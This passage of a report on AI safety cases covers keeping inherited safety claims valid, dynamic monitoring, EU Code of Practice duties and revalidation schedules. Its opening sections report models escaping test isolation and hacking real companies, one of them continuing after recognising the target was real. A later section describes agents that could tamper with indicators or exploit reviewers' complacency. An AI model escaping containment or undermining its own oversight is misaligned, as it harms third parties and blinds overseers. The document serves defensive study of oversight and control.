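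Irregular provided the test environment, so it was in the best position to check the connection. But the developers also had reason to check, because they supplied models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic lists several measures on both sides that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. It decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

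Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular in its statement. Google's head of security engineering told Sabin that her team had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, so each side may have believed that the other had dealt with the internet connection. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing on them with its customers. It would be sensible for that process to name one person who has to confirm the isolation before a test can start.

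#### How the error came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting two days later, for signs that a model had reached the internet. It went through 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

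Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers by the end of the month. Meta's statement followed in August. Google confirmed its incidents only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure because the companies suffered no harm. That decision is a problem for anyone who relies on the same evaluator, since a condition that has failed for one customer may be failing for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search brought Anthropic's total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

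The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Thousands of uneventful runs were therefore poor evidence that the environment was isolated. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the problem within a minute.

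For the same reason, the payroll company's infrastructure team has to test whether the agent can connect to the live database. Six months without an accident would not show that it can't, because the agent may have had no reason to connect.

#### What the incidents mean for claims about behaviour

Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but persuaded itself that it was not. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Google says its model also stopped. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

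These cases suggest that Larch's behavioural tendency needs another condition, that any information in the instructions about the model's surroundings is true. If the payroll company tells its agent that it is working on a test copy of the database when it is connected to the real one, the agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still delete everyone's salary records.

The capability limit also has a gap, because Larch's developer claimed only that the model cannot break into a *well-defended* network. According to Irregular, the website at the centre of the incidents lacked several common security practices, and most leading models could easily break into it. Larch might have been able to as well, without contradicting the developer's claim.

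#### Conditions that Anthropic now sets

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which include:

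- checking before every evaluation that the environment is isolated;
- asking the model, under close supervision, to look for ways out before the real tests begin;
- confirming that each task is possible, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another;
- stating limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment;
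- monitoring each run live and stopping it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Checking the environment beforehand would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Live monitoring covers that case better, because a model can make an isolation condition false after somebody has checked it.

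Anthropic does not require these practices of customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. That is reasonable for the furniture retailer, whose assistant can do little except answer questions. The payroll company would also be exempt if its agent ran on such a model, but because the agent can change live software, the company would still do well to adopt the isolation checks and live monitoring.

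The checks also have to be repeated. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but its engineers missed a little-known website. Even a correct check can go out of date, because people register new web addresses every day, so Irregular recommends checking the names again before each run.

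## Keeping inherited claims up to date

Irregular's advice to repeat a check before every run also applies to inherited claims. A customer may show in January that every condition of a claim holds, but the claim may be false by June even though the customer has changed nothing.

### What can make a claim out of date

Different people hear about different problems first:

| Event | Who usually learns first | How the news should reach deployments |
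|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The developer, before release | The developer announces it and lists the claims it has retested. Customers also check which version answers their requests. |
| A changed safeguard | The developer | The developer identifies the affected claims, without details that would help attackers. |
| A new tool or permission | An engineer at the customer | The access-control software alerts the person responsible for the deployment argument. |
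| A better way of drawing out a model's abilities | Anyone, including hobbyists | The developer watches for such methods, retests its inability claims and tells customers. |
| An incident or near miss | The organisation where it happens, or its victim | That organisation tells the developer, and the developer warns other customers. |
| The passing of time | Nobody | The claim has an expiry date, and somebody gets a reminder. |

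A new tool may look too minor to report. For example, an engineer at the payroll company might let the coding agent send email, since the change takes a minute and makes the agent more useful. The engineer may never have seen the safety case, which assumes that the agent can't contact anyone outside the company.

Better ways of drawing out a model's abilities are also easy to miss, because neither the model nor the deployment changes. When OpenAI described memory settings that nearly tripled a model's score on puzzle games, someone had to realise that the result also weakened inability claims tested without those settings.

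The most detailed rules on such events are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter. Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to keep monitoring a model after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can delay publication of an evaluator's findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. Customers may therefore rely on a false claim for six weeks after the developer learns it is false, unless the developer warns them.

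Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
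| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

These reports go to authorities, not customers. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy, also includes the separate chapter on transparency. Under that chapter, developers keep their documentation up to date and must normally answer a company's request for further necessary information within 14 days. But a company that doesn't know about a problem has no reason to ask, and these measures don't require the developer to alert every customer when a safety claim fails. The bank could put such a duty in its contract, with a deadline of, say, two working days.

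### Dynamic safety cases

A *dynamic safety case* links claims to measurements from the system in use. If a measurement crosses a set limit, software flags the linked claim so that everyone who relies on it can see it is in doubt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term and describes the aim as replacing the "world as imagined" by the designers with the "world as observed" in operation. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024.

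For the bank's invoice agent, some of the links might look like this:

| Claim or condition | Indicator | Limit | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is using the tested model version. | The version recorded with each answer | Any other version | Holds all payments |
| The agent can pay only through the approval system. | Payments without a matching approval | One | Suspends the agent |
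| Employees catch 98% of the frauds that the agent misses. | Planted frauds that employees miss | One | Flags the claim and alerts the head of accounts |
| Real invoices resemble the test invoices. | Share of invoices in a language that the tests didn't cover | 5% | Flags the fraud detection claim for a retest |

A flag shouldn't always stop the system. If employees really catch 98% of frauds, they will still miss 1 planted fraud in 50, so a single miss should prompt a closer look rather than a suspension.

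Indicators that count rare failures react slowly. Suppose the furniture retailer has shown that its support assistant gives a prohibited answer to no more than 1 in 10,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, it should see at most about three failures in 30 days, on average. If the software raises a flag at eight failures and the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it will raise a false alarm in only about 1% of 30-day periods. But if the failure rate triples, it will still raise no flag in about a third of them. These figures assume that the retailer detects every failure. Lowering the threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

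Monitoring the conditions that a claim depends on is usually quicker than testing the claim itself. For example, a changed version number is visible at the first request, long before anyone could measure a change in the failure rate. But this method only works for assumptions that someone has noticed.

The indicators themselves need protection. Barrett and colleagues warn that an agent inside an organisation could interfere with the process meant to check it, for example by shaping a review or making the case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow. An agent that can edit the log behind an indicator could also hide its mistakes, deliberately or by accident. The bank should keep the approval records somewhere the agent can't write to.

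#### Has anyone used them?

The self-driving vehicle industry has gone furthest in keeping safety claims up to date. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use *safety performance indicators* to gather data on possible violations of their safety claims. But *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* found no published template for building such monitoring into a safety argument.

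Dynamic safety cases for AI models still seem to be at the proposal stage. Lee and colleagues include a "continuous-evolution pattern" in their 2026 collection of templates. It combines controls on updates and rollbacks, comparisons between versions, and performance measures with alert thresholds. Each piece of evidence carries a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, so a reader can tell which model a result came from. Lee and colleagues do not report a developer using the pattern. OpenAI describes monitoring after launch and events that may lead to new tests, but no automatic link from a measurement to a claim. No AI developer seems to have published a full dynamic safety case, though some may use them internally.

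### How long a claim remains valid

Without live indicators, organisations rely on fixed periods and lists of events. Four approaches show how much the rules can differ:

| Source of the rule | Regular check | What else requires a new check |
|---|---|---|
| RobotCorp | The claim lasts three months. | Any change to the configuration, such as a new model version |
| Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | The next regular round of tests | In between, DeepMind relies on a margin below the danger level. |
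| OpenAI, in its May 2026 framework | Every six months, OpenAI decides whether its most capable models need an updated report. | Reasons to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. | Much the same reasons, with a longer list of examples |

RobotCorp's rule is the easiest to enforce because a change has an immediate consequence. If the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the agent loses permission to add code to products until the team revalidates the case. However, the rule only works if RobotCorp notices the change. RobotCorp is also fictional, so nobody knows how often the rule would stop its engineers from working. Three months can also be too long, since Barrett and colleagues list growth in capability during the claim period as one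 of RobotCorp's timing problems.

DeepMind tries to allow for such growth by setting an *alert threshold* below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80 and the alert threshold is 60. A model that scores 55 passes, and the 20-point gap is meant to cover any progress before the next test.

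This works only if the gap is larger than the progress. A change of settings alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games by 25 points, and a similar jump on a dangerous task would take a model from 55 to the danger level. This supports the outside reviewers' request to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also recommends asking for the reasons behind any validity period. DeepMind has since revised its framework, so its current practice may differ.

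The reviewers point out that a case can also weaken over time because people may come to rely on an AI system and check it less carefully, which a later model could exploit. A new model might get past oversight that held when the company tested it with the previous one, even if the written procedures are the same. Repeating the tests of human reviewers would reveal this, but repeating only the tests of the model would not.

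#### Rules based on events

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a developer to record the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer has to update its *Model Report*, the document that explains its safety assessment to the AI Office. The Code gives other examples of reasons for an update:

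- The model's abilities, tendencies, tools or available computing power change materially.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It need only complete other updates "within a reasonable amount of time". The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update, which includes a record of what changed and why. The developer doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

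OpenAI's framework, which the company calls a public summary of how it meets the Code, also commits it to recording foreseeable conditions. Its other commitments are slightly looser. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) have not changed. OpenAI's exemption depends only on capabilities and applies unless these have "materially changed". If a model got access to a new tool, or became more willing to ignore limits, without becoming more capable, OpenAI's exemption would apply but the Code's first exemption would not. OpenAI might still update the report under its separate rule on events, and its internal rules may be stricter than the summary.

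The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, so customers may not see the conditions that a developer records in it. Developers publish a shorter version when needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they can remove sensitive material from it. Customers should ask the developer for the conditions that affect them.

### Relying on a similar model

The Code's idea of a "similarly safe or safer" model lets a developer with several related models avoid repeating some of the tests on each one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives Anthropic's range as an example. If Anthropic shows that its large Opus model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, most of the work goes into Opus.

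The developer needs a "safe reference model" for the comparison. This model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. For another company's model, that means access to all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. The bank therefore couldn't use this route to compare two commercial models it reaches through their developers' servers.

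Allowing older models is the weaker part of the rule. A model can meet this requirement because of its release date, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard, though it must still meet the other requirements.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, summarises the comparison as based on benchmark performance and similarity in design. If a model is similarly safe, the developer can skip some of the Code's duties, including the six-month update if the comparison covers every serious risk the developer has identified. The developer may also not need independent outside evaluators. These exemptions are reasonable for a smaller model with the same safeguards. They are riskier if the benchmarks miss the behaviour that matters, since models with similar overall scores can fail in different ways.

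Comparing each model only with the one before it also lets small losses add up. Suppose the bank accepts a drop of up to 2 percentage points in fraud detection with each new model version. Five versions in a row could each be 1.5 points worse than the last and still pass, given enough test data. Detection would fall from 95% to 87.5%, and the agent would miss two and a half times as many frauds as at the start. The bank can avoid this by comparing every new version with the original result.

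### A register of 40 deployments

Suppose an insurance group uses Larch, the invented model from the earlier examples, in 40 deployments. The developer then discovers that Larch's classifier can't read text in pictures. Someone could upload a photograph of a handwritten prohibited request, and Larch would read the request even though the classifier hadn't checked it. This finding undermines the claim that Larch and its classifier together give a prohibited answer to no more than about 1 in 10,000 requests.

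The group keeps a register of the claims that each deployment uses. A search finds 19 deployments whose safety cases cite this claim directly. Another six use a shared letter-writing service whose safety case cites it. The finding therefore affects 25 deployments, but a search of only the deployments' own safety cases would have missed the six that use the shared service.

| Deployments | Number | What the register shows | Decision |
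|---|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on the claim | 15 | Their safety cases use other arguments. | Continue. |
| Block all pictures with the group's own software | 6 | Somebody tested the block last month. | Continue. |
| Have an employee read every answer before anyone else sees it | 4 | Employees caught the prohibited answers planted in a recent test. | Continue. |
| Have a second filter | 3 | The filter uses the same classifier. | Restrict to text. |
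| Have no other control but can work without pictures | 7 | The owner can switch off uploads. | Restrict to text. |
| Have no other control and need pictures | 5 | Staff assess photographs of damaged cars and houses. | Suspend automatic answers and retest. |

Ten of the 25 affected deployments can continue because a local control still suffices. The other 15 need a restriction or a retest. If the register had recorded only whether each deployment had a local control, three of those 15 would also have continued, even though their local control was a second filter that couldn't read pictures either.

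The entry for one of the deployments that need pictures might look like this:

| What the register records | Entry for the car damage assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Larch version 4.2 through the developer's API; reads photographs and answers customers |
| Inherited claim | Safeguard failure rate, third edition, used directly |
| Hazard covered | A customer gets malicious code or other prohibited help. |
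| Conditions and evidence | Every request passes through the classifier; the developer's daily test last passed yesterday. |
| Local controls and what they rely on | None |
| Possible restrictions | Have employees answer customers until a retest is complete |
| Owner | The head of motor claims, with a named deputy; either can suspend the assistant. |
| Expiry | Three months after the last review, or any change to the configuration |

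The configuration and the claim's edition matter because a later finding may affect only some versions. The owner's authority matters because the assistant could stay open for days if the message goes to someone who first has to arrange a meeting.

The ten deployments that continue are also less safe than before, because they now have only a local control against requests in pictures, where they used to have the classifier as well. The group could let them continue for a month and then review the decision.

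After repairing the classifier, the developer should test it with pictures and issue a fourth edition of the claim. The group can then move each affected deployment to the new edition after checking that the edition's conditions hold there. Marking the third edition as valid again would hide the change in evidence.

The developer needs its own, simpler list of which customers use which edition of each claim, so that it knows whom to warn. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't compile a complete list, so it has to publish the warning and hope that people who run the model see it.

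### Old versions that stay in use

Customers often keep an old model version because they have already tested it. OpenAI is scheduled to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but has not scheduled its removal from the API. A company that uses the model through the API can therefore keep its configuration and avoid retesting for now.

Claims about an old version of a model can still go out of date. Attackers may find new jailbreaks, better scaffolds may draw out more of its abilities, and the developer may change the classifiers around it. Removing a model from a large consumer product may also make new problems harder to find, because fewer people use the model and report what goes wrong.

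Under the Code, developers monitor a model until they stop offering it. They must update its report every six months only if it is among their most capable models on the market, so an older version may drop off this schedule while customers still depend on it. Developers must still update the report if they have reason to believe that the justification has been seriously undermined. They also keep earlier versions of the model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so customers of the oldest models may have the least documentation.

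A newer product can also still use an older model. For example, some requests that Claude Fable 5's classifiers block go to Claude Opus 4.8. A finding against Opus 4.8 could therefore affect a deployment whose owner thinks it uses only Fable 5, so the register should also list backup models.

Keeping the old version is sensible if the customer has set a date to stop using it. The customer can test the new version alongside the old one and switch when the important claims hold for the new one. If it waits until the developer announces that it will retire the old version, it may have to choose between an untested model and no model. It should switch sooner if the new version fixes a weakness that matters in its deployment.

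### How often to revalidate

Checking claims often costs money, and checking them rarely leaves people relying on false ones. Suppose a check costs the bank £10,000. About once a year, something makes an important claim false without anyone noticing, and each month of relying on the false claim costs the bank £15,000 on average. If such events are equally likely at any time, the bank will discover them halfway between two checks on average:

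| Time between checks | Cost of checks per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £120,000 | £7,500 | £127,500 |
| 3 months | £40,000 | £22,500 | £62,500 |
| 4 months | £30,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |
| 6 months | £20,000 | £45,000 | £65,000 |
| 12 months | £10,000 | £90,000 | £100,000 |

Checking every four months costs the bank least, but any interval from three to six months costs nearly the same. The bank would gain more from noticing problems between checks. If automatic indicators revealed half of these problems immediately, checking every six months would cost £42,500 a year, including losses. The indicators would therefore be worth up to £17,500 a year to the bank.

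Checking very often can also make each check worse. Staff who have to approve the same claim every month may stop reading the evidence. Teams may put off useful security updates, as railway engineers do, because every update means another test. Some checks are also too large to repeat often. Repeating the outside review of DeepMind's case every three months would take six people one day a week each, all year.

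The Code offers a reasonable compromise, with lighter tests at chosen points and a full assessment when there is reason for one. These points can depend, for example, on time, computing power, new tools or wider access. Customers could do the same by checking version numbers and permissions continuously, rerunning a small set of tests after each change, and running the full retest only when a check fails or the expiry date arrives. The developer can also rerun its tests of the unmodified model once for everyone, so customers only need to recheck their own conditions.

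The calculation is much less useful for a claim that the model can't break into computer networks, because nobody can confidently estimate the average monthly loss from a rare disaster. If new evidence seriously weakens such a claim, customers should restrict the agents that depend on it while they wait for the retest, because they can at least estimate the cost of a few idle days.
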